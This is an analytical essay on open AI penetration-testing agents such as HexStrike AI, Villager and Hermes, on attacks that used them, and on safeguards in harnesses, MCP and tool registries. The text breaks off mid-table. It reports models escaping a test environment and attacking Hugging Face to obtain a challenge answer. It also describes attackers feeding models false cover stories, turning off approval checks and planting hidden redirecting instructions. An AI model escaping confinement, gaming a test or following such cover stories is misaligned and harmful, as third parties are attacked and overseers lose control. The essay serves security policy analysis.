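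Open frameworks don't offer the same opportunity, because their licences let anyone run them. A server running Sliver doesn't infringe copyright, and Sliver's developers have no customer list that separates testers from criminals. Police can still seize servers, but they need evidence of a crime for each one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* compares the rapid adoption of Villager, an AI penetration-testing agent, to Cobalt Strike's history. Villager's developers, however, released it publicly, without a list of approved buyers.

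## HexStrike AI and Villager: penetration-testing agents released openly

Villager and HexStrike AI are penetration-testing harnesses that their developers made available to anyone. Villager appeared on 23 July 2025 in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python software. Six weeks later, the security company Check Point warned about HexStrike AI, which was also newly released.

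### A model with a box of existing tools

HexStrike AI connects a model over MCP to more than 150 security tools, most of which penetration testers already used. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) calls them 150 "specialised AI agents", but the trade publication SC Media counts only about a dozen agents, for tasks such as exploit development and vulnerability research. The user can give a vague order, such as to exploit a certain product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, a layer of software then turns this into a sequence of technical steps suited to the target.

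Villager works as an MCP client, the side of the connection that calls tools. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025), written for the AI security company Straiker, describes its design. The operator states an objective in plain language, and a DeepSeek model divides it into subtasks. Villager runs independent subtasks at the same time and prompts the model for a new plan when one fails. It can start temporary Kali Linux systems, operate a web browser or run code directly.

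The temporary systems delete themselves and their activity logs after 24 hours, which is odd for a testing product because testers have to tell the client what they did. Regalado and Rousseau found that the earlier product from Cyberspike, the Chinese group behind Villager, was a repackaged version of AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. That product could record keystrokes and take over webcams.

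### What forum posts and download counts can show

Check Point based its warning on posts in criminal forums. Within hours of HexStrike AI's release, people there were discussing how to use it against three flaws in Citrix NetScaler network equipment. Citrix had announced the flaws on 26 August, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025). Some posters claimed that the tool greatly reduced the time needed to exploit the flaws.

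iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that the published evidence consisted of screenshots of posts by alleged attackers. The posts are good evidence of interest, but they don't confirm that anyone broke into a device with HexStrike AI, and people on such forums have reasons to boast. In a later summary, Check Point Research nevertheless stated as fact that the tool cut exploitation time from days to minutes.

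Google had better evidence because the attackers were using its Gemini model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* describes how APT31, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, gave the model an invented cover story and tested HexStrike's MCP tools while analysing specific American targets. This confirms that a serious attacker experimented with HexStrike AI, but not that the group broke into any network.

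The main evidence on Villager is a download count. Regalado and Rousseau reported 10,030 downloads by 11 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) soon put the number at nearly 11,000. The count doesn't show who downloaded the package. It includes downloads by testers and researchers, repeat downloads by the same person, and downloads by automated systems that copy or scan everything on PyPI. The headline of ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* nevertheless attributed the downloads to "hackers".

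Ten thousand downloads in 50 days is about 200 a day, yet Straiker saw only slightly more than 200 every three days during its investigation. Most of the downloads must therefore have come in a burst at some other time, which could have been caused by automated copying of a new package or by a rush of interested people. An upload to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, shows only that someone had a copy of Villager, though Straiker took the tool's presence there as proof of active use.

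There is stronger evidence that attackers used CyberStrikeAI, the platform that ThreatBook later closed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru linked it to a suspected Russian-speaking attacker's campaign against FortiGate firewalls. The campaign hit hundreds of firewalls around the world. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that 21 internet addresses ran the platform between 20 January and 26 February 2026, and that one of them had communicated with breached firewalls. Nobody has published who ran the other 20, so the share of users who were attackers is unknown, but even one attacker with such a tool can do a great deal of harm.

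### JadePuffer and the Thai Finance Ministry

Happe and colleagues cite two incidents from the summer of 2026 as signs of how attacks are developing. They describe the JadePuffer operation as the first documented ransomware attack performed entirely by a language model, and say that attackers used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. The investigators' own accounts describe more human involvement in both cases.

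The security company Sysdig calls whoever attacked one unnamed victim in late June JadePuffer. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that an AI agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, and then moved to a production server. The agent stole credentials, encrypted and destroyed data, and delivered the ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, and once diagnosed an error and deployed a corrected version in 31 seconds.

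But Sysdig's Michael Clark told CyberScoop that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers. The agent also logged in to the database with a password that had not come from the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thought the operator looked like an amateur. Nobody had stored the keys needed to decrypt the data or given the victim a bitcoin address for the ransom. If Clark and Walton are both right, the agent let someone with little skill do serious damage, even though that person couldn't make money from it.

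The Thai case came to light because the attackers left a server open to the public. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, recovered 585 files from it, including stolen credentials, exploit code and a few logs from an agent called Hermes. The logs show the agent examining ministry computers, looking for ways to gain more privileges and searching documents. The investigators could not determine how the attackers first got in, and they found no evidence that data had left the network. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion.

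Hermes is a general-purpose agent that Nous Research, an AI research company, released in February 2026. By July, more than 140,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given it a star, a mark of approval. Withholding HexStrike AI and Villager would not have affected the Thai operation, and a restriction broad enough to cover Hermes would also have affected many people with no interest in hacking.

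Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker using Hermes, this time with DeepSeek and added skills for attacking systems. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, using both autonomous and manual methods. The autonomous attacks that Unit 42 could reconstruct all failed, because the targets lacked a necessary setting or required a login. Unit 42 thinks these attacks came close to working, and weaker settings on the targets would have made a difference. The damage in this campaign came from the attacker's manual work, in which he stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent then exposed the whole operation by publishing his home directory on the internet.

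### Three kinds of indeterminacy

Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from older attack tools in three ways at once:

- **Behaviour.** An older scanner follows fixed rules and gives much the same result each time. A language model may choose different actions on each run, and its explanation of a choice may be an invention after the fact. Users can also replace the model after the tool's release.
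- **Impact.** The author of an exploit for one flaw can warn the manufacturer and wait for a patch before publishing. The author of an agent has nobody in particular to warn, because the agent looks for flaws in whatever it meets. A website could also contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent to another target.
- **Users.** People used to need long training to run such attacks, and the training usually included some professional ethics. An agent supplies much of the skill without the ethics.

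Earlier tools also lack some of these limits. Fuzzers find unpredictable flaws, but they only produce reports, and using them well takes expertise. A vulnerability scanner can have unpredictable effects on the delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people have access to the plant. In each case, the remaining limits compensate for the missing ones. Happe and colleagues say that an agent removes all three limits together.

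An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports the part about impact. During a test of hacking ability, the company's models broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answer to one of the test's challenges. Nobody at OpenAI had intended to attack another company. The models used two previously unknown flaws and stolen credentials, according to The Record. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later.

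Metasploit is a harder test of the argument, since it too gave exploits to people who could not have written them. Happe and colleagues point to its curated exploits and human operator, but these limits mainly restrain careless users. Anyone can write a module for Metasploit, and Hunt.io and Diachenko found one on the server used against the Thai ministry. Having a human choose the target does not protect an organisation which that person intends to attack.

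A malicious Metasploit user had time to attack only so many networks, because someone had to read each result, choose the next step and repair whatever failed. Agents relax that limit. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target-selection work within minutes. For deliberate attacks, agents differ from Metasploit more in how much human labour they need than in their unpredictability. Unpredictable behaviour mainly endangers honest users and the people near their targets, though it can also hurt an attacker, as it did when Hermes published its operator's files.

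### A stronger model in an old harness

Because the model can be replaced, Happe and colleagues propose a thought experiment. A tool-maker builds a penetration-testing agent with the best available safeguards to keep it from attacking systems outside the agreed test. Later, a user swaps in a new model, or the supplier upgrades the existing one. The tool has not changed, but the new model is capable enough to get round the safeguards. In this scenario, nobody could reasonably have foreseen this when the tool-maker released the tool.

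Happe and colleagues conclude that the tool-maker helped cause the harm but is hard to blame for it, because blame usually requires that a person could have foreseen and prevented the outcome. If tool-makers cannot guarantee that their safeguards will work, proportionate limits on access to dangerous models and tools may be justified, at least until defenders are better prepared or reliable controls exist.

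The conclusion about blame depends heavily on assuming that the failure was unforeseeable. A developer may not be able to predict how a future model will defeat a particular safeguard, but can certainly predict that models will get stronger. Happe and Cito's own prototype, Cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models that appeared around November 2025. After that jump and the Hugging Face breach, a developer who publishes an agent with replaceable models has had fair warning that a stronger model may defeat its safeguards.

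The developer's choice of safeguard also matters. Telling the model to stay within the agreed scope of the test works only if the model follows the instruction. A check in ordinary code outside the model doesn't depend on that, although a sufficiently capable model might find a flaw in it.

### A list of permitted targets

*PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) describes a framework with a check of the second kind. The list of permitted target addresses is fixed when the operator starts the framework's MCP server, and each scanning tool refuses any address not on the list. The server accepts connections only from the same computer, logs every call, and offers no MCP tools for writing files or running repair scripts. All these protections are on by default.

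Suppose a consultant has permission to test one office network, and a malicious document causes her AI application to try to scan a neighbouring company. PentestChain's check would block the scan, and would usually also block one caused by a mistyped address. The check is less useful in a framework like Villager, where the agent can also run code directly and so may be able to reach the network without using the tool that contains the check.

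The software enforces the operator's list but cannot check whether the owners of the listed systems agreed to the testing, so an operator who wants to attack a stranger can add the stranger's address. Patel and Almaiah therefore overstate the list's effect when they write that it turns authorised testing "from a stated policy into an enforced precondition". Their threat analysis considers an AI application that misdirects the tool against the operator's wishes, and they reasonably rate the remaining risk from that threat as low.

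If another built-in check got in the way, the operator could delete it from the source code, though often this is unnecessary. Hermes asks for approval before running dangerous commands, but a standard option, "YOLO mode", turns these requests off, and the attackers in Thailand used it. Happe and colleagues add that keeping the code secret is a weaker defence than it used to be, because language models can help people analyse and reconstruct closed programs.

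Safeguards on someone else's server are harder to remove. The attacker Unit 42 investigated had switched off the permission checks in four coding tools on his own machine. He could not do the same to OpenAI's systems, which refused requests that broke the company's rules and eventually flagged and disabled an account believed to be his. He relied on DeepSeek instead, so the refusals limited his choice of model but did not end the campaign.

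The share of attacker use that a target list in open code stops (*a*) is almost zero, and the share of defender use it stops (*d*) is very small. The list is still worth having because it can help prevent harmful accidents and takes an honest tester only a moment.

### Review before release and the need for cheap testing

Checks inside a published tool can't stop a determined attacker, so some control would have to come before publication. Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from the oversight of dual-use biology. Institutional review boards would judge how a new security model might spread and who might misuse it. Researchers would keep a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own in an isolated environment and not publish it openly. The paper also recommends that tool-makers publish a safety review stating which actions the harness refuses, which it can't reliably refuse,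 and how others might modify it. It recommends that they test at least two models, to separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

PentestChain shows why existing university review is not enough. The project involved no human subjects, so human-subjects ethics review did not cover it. The researchers applied their institution's ethics code to the experiments and to disclosure, tested only systems they owned, and judged for themselves that publication would do more good than harm. A review board could have asked an outsider to examine that judgement.

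A board would have had no power over Villager, which came from a private group in China, and probably little over most hobbyists and companies. Biology review has the same weakness with private laboratories, but setting up a laboratory is expensive, while Happe and colleagues point out that an off-the-shelf model costs very little to start using. Their thought experiment also counts against relying on a single review before release, because a board can examine a harness only with the models available at the time. If a stronger model makes the harness dangerous a year later, nobody can recall the copies.

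The EU's AI Act might offer another way to restrict these tools. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but Happe and colleagues note that an open-source release might count as putting a system into service. The system could then fall under the Act if it qualified as high-risk. It is uncertain how regulators will treat such releases.

The main objection to holding tools back is that small organisations need cheap testing. Patel and Almaiah designed PentestChain for organisations that cannot afford to run the most advanced models continuously. It makes most of its attack decisions from a fixed list of known exploits and uses a small model for supporting work, so it cost nothing in model fees in their tests. They argue that publishing it adds little danger because it introduces no new exploits and only makes existing ones more accessible and easier to use at scale. But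 Happe and colleagues are worried about that accessibility and scale, so Patel and Almaiah concede a good part of the opposing case.

The benefit is also less certain than a price of zero suggests. Patel and Almaiah cite an earlier agent that exploited known flaws for an average of $3.52 a run, and even a small firm could afford that for an occasional test. Fees matter more for continuous testing, but neither the $3.52 nor the price of zero includes the time of someone who understands the results. Four of PentestChain's five test systems were deliberately vulnerable. On the fifth, a modern and largely patched computer, it listed seven known flaws but did not break in. That may have been the correct result, but a small organisation can learn little from it about how well the tool would find weaknesses in a typical office network.

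Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after AI-generated nonsense had overwhelmed them and the share of valid reports had fallen from a long-term level of 15% to 5% in 2025. Happe and colleagues report that quality has since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good reports. The better reports help security, but the same few people still have to handle them.

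Review before release therefore seems most worthwhile for research that would give attackers an ability they can't already get from public tools. Blocking another framework that only connects a model to Nmap and Metasploit would deprive small defenders of a useful tool, while attackers could still use Hermes. Most small organisations need the test more than the source code, so a hosted service could also meet much of the demand. Amazon began selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026. The host could require proof that the customer controls the target, perhaps by asking the customer to place a code on the target's website, and customers could not remove that check.

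## The Model Context Protocol: what a protocol can see and refuse

An operator can delete a safeguard from any one harness, so it looks attractive to put the safeguard in MCP, the protocol that many harnesses share. Whether this could work depends on what MCP messages contain and who can reject them.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI services. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026.

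### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop in the Kali example. It keeps the conversation, controls which connections are allowed and handles the user's consent. Inside the host, each client manages the connection to one server, so a host that uses three servers runs three clients. The servers offer the tools, either from the user's computer or over the internet.

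A server receives only the information it needs for its task. This protects users, because a malicious server can't read the whole conversation or see what other servers returned. It also means the operator of an honest scanning service can't see why someone wants a scan.

Before July, a client and server began with a handshake and could then share a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request must now be self-contained, and a server must not rely on earlier requests to establish who the client is. To notice that one customer has scanned a thousand addresses, an operator must link the requests some other way, such as by the customer's account.

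### The messages behind a port scan

Suppose the tester from the Kali example repeats the scan of Nmap's practice machine with the current version. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. One of them is a port scanner that takes an address and some options.
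2. The host passes the list to the model, which chooses the scanner and fills in the address.
3. The host shows the request to the tester, who can refuse it. The specification recommends this step but does not require it.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the name of the tool and the address.
5. The server runs Nmap and returns the open ports as text, which the host gives to the model.

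The server's operator can learn the following from the request in step 4. The details about the client come from Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

| Information | In the request? | How far the operator can trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version and the client's technical capabilities | Always | Far enough to process the message |
| Name and version of the client software | Usually | Not at all for security, because the client supplies them and nobody verifies them |
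| Tool and target address | Always | Fully, since they determine what runs |
| User's account | Only if the server demands an access token | As far as the issuer of the token checked the user |
| What the user typed, and why | No | – |
| Permission from the target's owner | No | – |

A server must reject a request that lacks a required field, and it can return errors for an unknown tool or an unsupported version. These standard errors concern the form of the message, so a stranger's address in an otherwise valid request would not cause one.

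A server's author can have users answer questions before a tool runs. The server first returns a short form, and the client then repeats the request with the user's answers. The author of a scanner could use the form to ask who approved the test. But the attackers in the Cairn case already declared that a customer had approved every operation, so a form would not have stopped them.

### Permission to use the scanner

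MCP has an authorisation system, but it only covers access to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the system optional and defines it only for connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. If a server uses it, the client's first request fails with an error pointing it to a login service. The user logs in there and approves the connection, and the client receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

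The token works only for that server and can have a limited scope. A client that asks for more than the token's scope allows gets another error. The server can also leave out tools that the scope does not cover, so a company offering hosted testing could hide its exploits from customers it had not vetted.

This is the right permission to check for a server that reads a company's files, because the company decides who can read them. With a port scanner, the token shows that the user may use the scanner, but the owner of the scanned machine takes no part in the exchange.

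*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties a typical deployment may involve: a user, a host, clients, servers, login services, and the databases and other services behind them. A database can require a credential before it responds, but a machine scanned with Nmap receives ordinary network packets, not MCP messages, so even a perfect MCP credential would not reach it.

The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, so there may be no credential at all. If the server runs as a local process, developers following the specification take credentials from the computer's environment, which an attacker controls on his own machine.

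### The label on a port scanner

A server can also label its tools. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) describes four labels, which state whether a tool

- only reads, or also changes things,
- makes destructive changes,
- is safe to call again with the same inputs, and
- deals with an open world of outside systems.

If the labels are missing, the host should assume the worst about each.

Hosts mainly use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. A read-only tool from a trusted server might run without a prompt, while a destructive one triggers a warning. This is a poor check on misuse. A port scan normally changes nothing on the target, so an honest author could label the scanner read-only, and the host might then skip the only point where a person would have looked at the address. The fourth label would show that the tool contacts outside systems, but its main use is to warn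 the host that the returned text could contain hostile instructions.

The labels protect only the tool's user, and only if the server is honest. While the labels were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and telling clients not to rely on hints from untrusted servers. The blog distinguishes hints from contracts, which are enforced, and argues that contracts belong in the authorisation system, the connection or the environment where the tool runs. A ban on scanning strangers' systems would have to be enforced, so by that argument it would belong in one of those places.

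### The case for neutrality

The best-known argument for keeping such rules out of a protocol comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark. They considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. Even if every link in the network checks for errors, the file can still be damaged in a computer's memory or on its disk. To be certain the copy is correct, the programs at the two ends have to compare it with the original. More generally, the network cannot completely perform a function that depends on knowledge at the ends, although a partial check in the network may improve performance.

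Permission to scan depends on that kind of knowledge, since it comes from an agreement between the tester and the target's owner. The argument is even stronger here than for file transfer, because an attacker wants to defeat the check, while both ends of a file transfer want it to work.

Anyone can read the MCP specification and write software that follows it without asking the maintainers. When the host and server run on the same computer, no third party sees their messages. The introduction on the official MCP site sets out principles of consent and safety, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An agent that can run commands directly doesn't need MCP to start Nmap.

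Clark returned to the subject with Marjory Blumenthal in *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (2001). The early internet's designers could largely assume that the people at each end trusted one another. By 2001 users needed protection from other users, and employers and governments wanted some control over users' communications. Blumenthal and Clark discussed remedies such as trusted third parties and labels on content, and worried about losing anonymity and the openness that had allowed new applications to appear.

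Their answer does not refute the 1984 argument as a claim about what information the network can have. But a message can carry a statement from someone who has the information the network lacks, and the recipient can refuse to act without that statement.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to behave well with training drivers, and shared systems outside the model with traffic lights and speed cameras. Web browsers already warn users about sites that lack the secure protocol HTTPS, and services could likewise avoid agents that lack certain credentials.

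MCP requests could carry such credentials in their metadata field, where outside developers can define their own entries. A group of testing companies could therefore start exchanging proof of permission without the maintainers' approval. Other companies' software would ignore entries it didn't recognise.

### Signed identity

Chan and colleagues define "identity binding" as authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only when necessary, as an internet provider does in a criminal investigation. Each running agent could also have its own ID, which would help investigators connect the pieces when someone divides a harmful job among several agents.

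The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show what the sender intends, so the recipient needs either a reason to trust the key's owner or a way to hold them responsible afterwards.

The service that an agent contacts would have to check the agent's identity. This is feasible for a bank or a marketplace, which already requires an account. It is much harder for a computer that accepts traffic from the whole internet, because ordinary programs have no agent ID. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could extend such a system to all software. Nmap is ordinary software, so an attacker could run it without a signature and the scan would look like any other.

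Honest users would lose some privacy. A leak could expose them to harassment or discourage whistleblowers, and a record of an agent's habits could help an attacker choose which websites to booby-trap. Criminals can also steal IDs.

The organisations that issue certificates need checking too. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A certificate for "authorised security agents" could attract untrustworthy applicants in the same way.

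### Proof of the owner's permission

A credential could authorise the scan itself. The target's owner would sign a statement naming the tester, the addresses, the permitted actions and the dates. Before running Nmap, the server would check the signature and confirm that the signer controlled those addresses. Issuers of website certificates already check control of a domain, so part of this process exists.

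For a tester with a contract, this might take a few minutes. Other honest users would have more difficulty:

- **Internal networks.** Many organisations use the same ranges of private addresses, so an outside service can't tell from an address whose printer it is about to scan.
- **Rented systems.** A company may control its website but not the cloud provider's equipment underneath, and both may have a say in what testers can do.
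- **Research without permission.** A strict rule would have required Microsoft's investigators to get criminals' consent before examining their Cobalt Strike servers.

The credential also reveals when a company will be tested. An attacker who obtained that information could time an intrusion so that the company's staff mistook it for the test.

Whoever runs the server must perform the check, so if the attacker runs the server, the check has the same weakness as PentestChain's list of targets. Proof of permission is therefore useful mainly at a hosted service.

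### Reporting an incident

The third addition would be a standard way to report harm from an agent. Chan and colleagues include incident reporting among the systems for dealing with problems after they occur. Unlike a signature or a permit, a report can come from the victim, so an attacker can't prevent one by leaving something out of a message.

The victim still has to notice the attack and find someone who can act. Someone whose system is port-scanned can see the internet address the scan came from, but not which model, harness or MCP server was behind it. The hosting company could trace the address to a customer, and a tool's operator might trace it to an account if it kept records.

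MCP leaves most record keeping to developers, and the NSA reports that many keep only minimal logs or none. The agency recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. A penetration tester's logs would then list clients' weaknesses, so a breach of the logs could be worse than the incidents they were meant to explain. Someone must also assess reports of misuse, since an attacker could file false ones to get a competitor's or defender's account closed.

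### Services that demand credentials

Even with these additions, a protocol could not refuse anyone by itself. A specification can require software to reject requests without a credential, but people can write software that ignores the requirement. A service can refuse users because it controls something they want.

An attacker who omits a credential loses only what the service controls. Suppose a hosted scanner blocks 90% of attackers with a permission check, but 95% of those blocked run Nmap themselves. The check then stops 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of attacker use. If the paperwork also drives away 5% of honest users, the selectivity is 4.5/5, or 0.9, and the restriction hinders defenders slightly more than attackers. If only 30% of the blocked attackers could find a substitute, the same check would stop 63% of attacker use, and its selectivity would be 12.6.

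Credentials are therefore worth requiring for things that are hard to replace, such as a leading closed model or access to a company's internal database, but they make little sense for a free port scanner.

Chan and colleagues suggest that services could create separate channels for agents and attract them with faster access or higher usage limits. A service could then require IDs in the agent channel or shut it down during an incident. They wrote in 2025, when agents often struggled with websites built for people, and warned that the incentive to use a separate channel might not last. Villager can already operate a web browser, so an attacker's agent could use the human channel instead.

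Companies can also impose rules on their own agents. The developer of a remote scanning tool can mark the target address so that the client copies it into the header of the web request. The company's network equipment can then read the header and block requests whose target is outside an approved range. This would catch many mistakes, as well as scans caused by hidden instructions in a document, but it would not stop an outsider who never uses the company's network.

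### Which layer detected the 2025 campaign

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a useful test because the attackers used both MCP and a hosted model. Their MCP servers let Claude Code run commands on penetration-testing machines, operate a browser and confirm that exploits had worked. The attackers controlled both the harness's framework and the servers, so they could have removed any check at either end of the MCP connection.

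Anthropic supplied the model, which needed the instructions and the results of earlier tool calls to choose each next step. Because this information passed through Anthropic's servers, the company could see far more than the operator of a single MCP server could, including the false story about defensive tests and the pace of the work, which reached several requests a second.

The model itself acted as if the story were true. According to Anthropic, the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. The company then spent ten days investigating, notifying victims and working with the authorities. A supplier can search a customer's whole history for a pattern across many requests, which a stateless protocol is badly suited to do.

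Detection still came too late for some victims. The account comes from the company that detected the campaign, and nobody knows how many similar campaigns it missed. Requiring verified identity might have exposed the attackers' claim to work for a security firm, though a state-sponsored group could perhaps have used a front company or stolen credentials.

### Who can change the protocols

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. MCP's Core Maintainers help decide which changes enter the specification. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol Blog announced two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

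The maintainers could require an identity field, and major companies would probably adopt it. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic all have people in the group working on tool labels, and these companies build both hosts and servers. They have influence because they decide what their own products accept. But attackers could keep using an older version of MCP between programs they control.

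Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has a similar limit. MCP mainly connects an agent to tools, while A2A lets agents from different developers give one another tasks. Each A2A agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the login it requires. The developer can sign the card, which helps others detect forgeries but does not prove that a third party has agreed to a scan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A in March 2026. The paper concludes that existing agent protocols and identity products leave a "legal attribution gap", roughly the problem of connecting an agent's action to someone who is legally responsible for it.

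Standards bodies are working on parts of this problem. MCP's authorisation system builds on OAuth, a family of login standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force. A newer OAuth draft lets a client identify itself by a web address where its developer publishes a description. This identifies the software but not the person using it. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, published a paper on identity management for AI agents. In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents.

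*AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no technical standard covered a delegation from the moment a person gives an agent authority until that authority ends. Even a complete standard would record what the agent's user had delegated, not whether the target's owner had given permission. Someone outside the attacker's control would still have to ask for that permission. MCP's maintainers can refuse or remove listings on one service of their own, the official MCP Registry.

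## The MCP Registry and ClawHub: what tool and skill registries refuse to list

MCP's maintainers can't stop anyone from using the protocol, but they can decide which servers appear in the official MCP Registry, which they opened in September 2025 and still call a preview. One of the largest registries for skills is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that went viral in early 2026. The MCP Registry points to programs stored elsewhere, whereas ClawHub hosts the skills themselves, so its staff can remove the files.

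### How the MCP Registry works

A developer who wants to list a weather server first publishes the program somewhere public, such as npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. She then sends the MCP Registry a short file with the server's name, location, description and instructions for starting it. According to Model Context Protocol, the name must begin with a GitHub account or web domain that she has proved she controls. For example, only the owner of the GitHub account "alice" can publish under `io.github.alice`. This makes it hard to impersonate a known publisher, but an attacker can still open his own account.

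The maintainers expect AI applications to read from other catalogues, called subregistries, rather than from the Registry directly. Subregistries copy the Registry's entries about once an hour and can add ratings and security checks or make their own selection. A company can also run a private subregistry that lists only the servers its staff may use.

The Registry's maintainers don't scan the servers' code. They leave that to the package registries that hold the programs and the catalogues that copy the Registry's entries. Some of those catalogues are much more selective than the Registry. The terms of Anthropic's own directory let the company remove any server at any time and for any reason.

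### A permissive policy that bans "hacking tools"

*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from Model Context Protocol, describes the Registry as "quite permissive". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They keep servers that are badly written, insecure or pornographic, and tell users to assume little or no moderation.

But the policy lists "hacking tools" as an example of illegal content, alongside obscenity and copyright violations, without defining the term. Read broadly, it would exclude HexStrike AI, Kali's MCP server and perhaps anything that runs Nmap. It could also be read to exclude only tools that are illegal to distribute, which often depends on the supplier's intent. UK law, for example, makes it an offence to supply a tool intending that someone will use it for computer crime, or believing that someone is likely to. A maintainer who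 has only a tool's name and description can't tell what its supplier intended or believed.

The rule on malware is clearer. The maintainers remove malware whatever the publisher intended, and the terms of use forbid developers from sharing it "even in good faith or for research purposes" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The terms also require everyone to use listed servers lawfully, but like the notice on CyberStrikeAI, this requirement restrains only people who are willing to obey it.

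Penetration-testing servers are easy to find in other catalogues despite the maintainers' ban on "hacking tools", whatever they meant by that term. Glama has a whole category for them, *Penetration Testing*. Smithery's *hexstrike-ai* offers a copy of HexStrike AI that a user can connect with one command. Drio's *pentest-mcp-server MCP server* describes a tool for "authorized penetration testing". The listing's address contains a name in the official Registry's format, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the entry came from there.

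When the maintainers remove a server from the MCP Registry, they mark it "deleted", but anyone can still read its entry through the Registry's API. The entry still gives the location of the program, which stays on npm or GitHub. Other catalogues don't have to delete their copies of the entry, and the maintainers couldn't use copyright to force them to, because publishers place their entries irrevocably in the public domain.

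Deleted entries are worth keeping because operators of other catalogues need to know what the maintainers have removed so they can remove it too. Companies can also check whether they have installed a server that has since been withdrawn. This works well for malware, which nobody wants to install, but an attacker can use the same record to find a working attack tool. The maintainers erase an entry only in extreme cases, such as when the description is itself unlawful.

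### What a skill contains

The main part of a skill is a text file called SKILL.md. *HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, describes the file as a short header with the skill's name and purpose, followed by instructions on when to use the skill, which tools to run and how to present the results. When an agent starts, it loads only the headers of its installed skills. It reads a skill's full instructions when it picks that skill for a task.

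Many skills contain no program code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found executable code in 44.3% of 48,682 skills collected from ClawHub in March 2026, and the rest were pure text.

Code is easier to check than written instructions because its behaviour follows from fixed rules. An analyst can trace data through a program, from the user's input to a dangerous command, and antivirus software can compare a file with known malware. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, notes that scanners built for binary files largely miss written instructions. An author can also rephrase an instruction in many ways without changing what the agent does.

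The effect of an instruction also depends on where the agent runs. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that the same text can give an agent different powers on two computers, because each computer's settings determine which tools the agent may use. A reviewer who sees only the instruction "Copy the customer database to this address" also can't tell whether it will be a routine backup of the user's own database or theft of someone else's.

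### ClawHub's rule on security tools

ClawHub's rules, set out in OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, address dual use much more directly than the MCP Registry's do. Under them, the same topic can be acceptable in a defensive or consent-based setting and unacceptable when someone packages it "as an abuse workflow".

| | MCP Registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools | No separate rule, but "hacking tools" count as illegal content | Allowed if "framed for authorized review", with evidence preserved and clear points for human approval |
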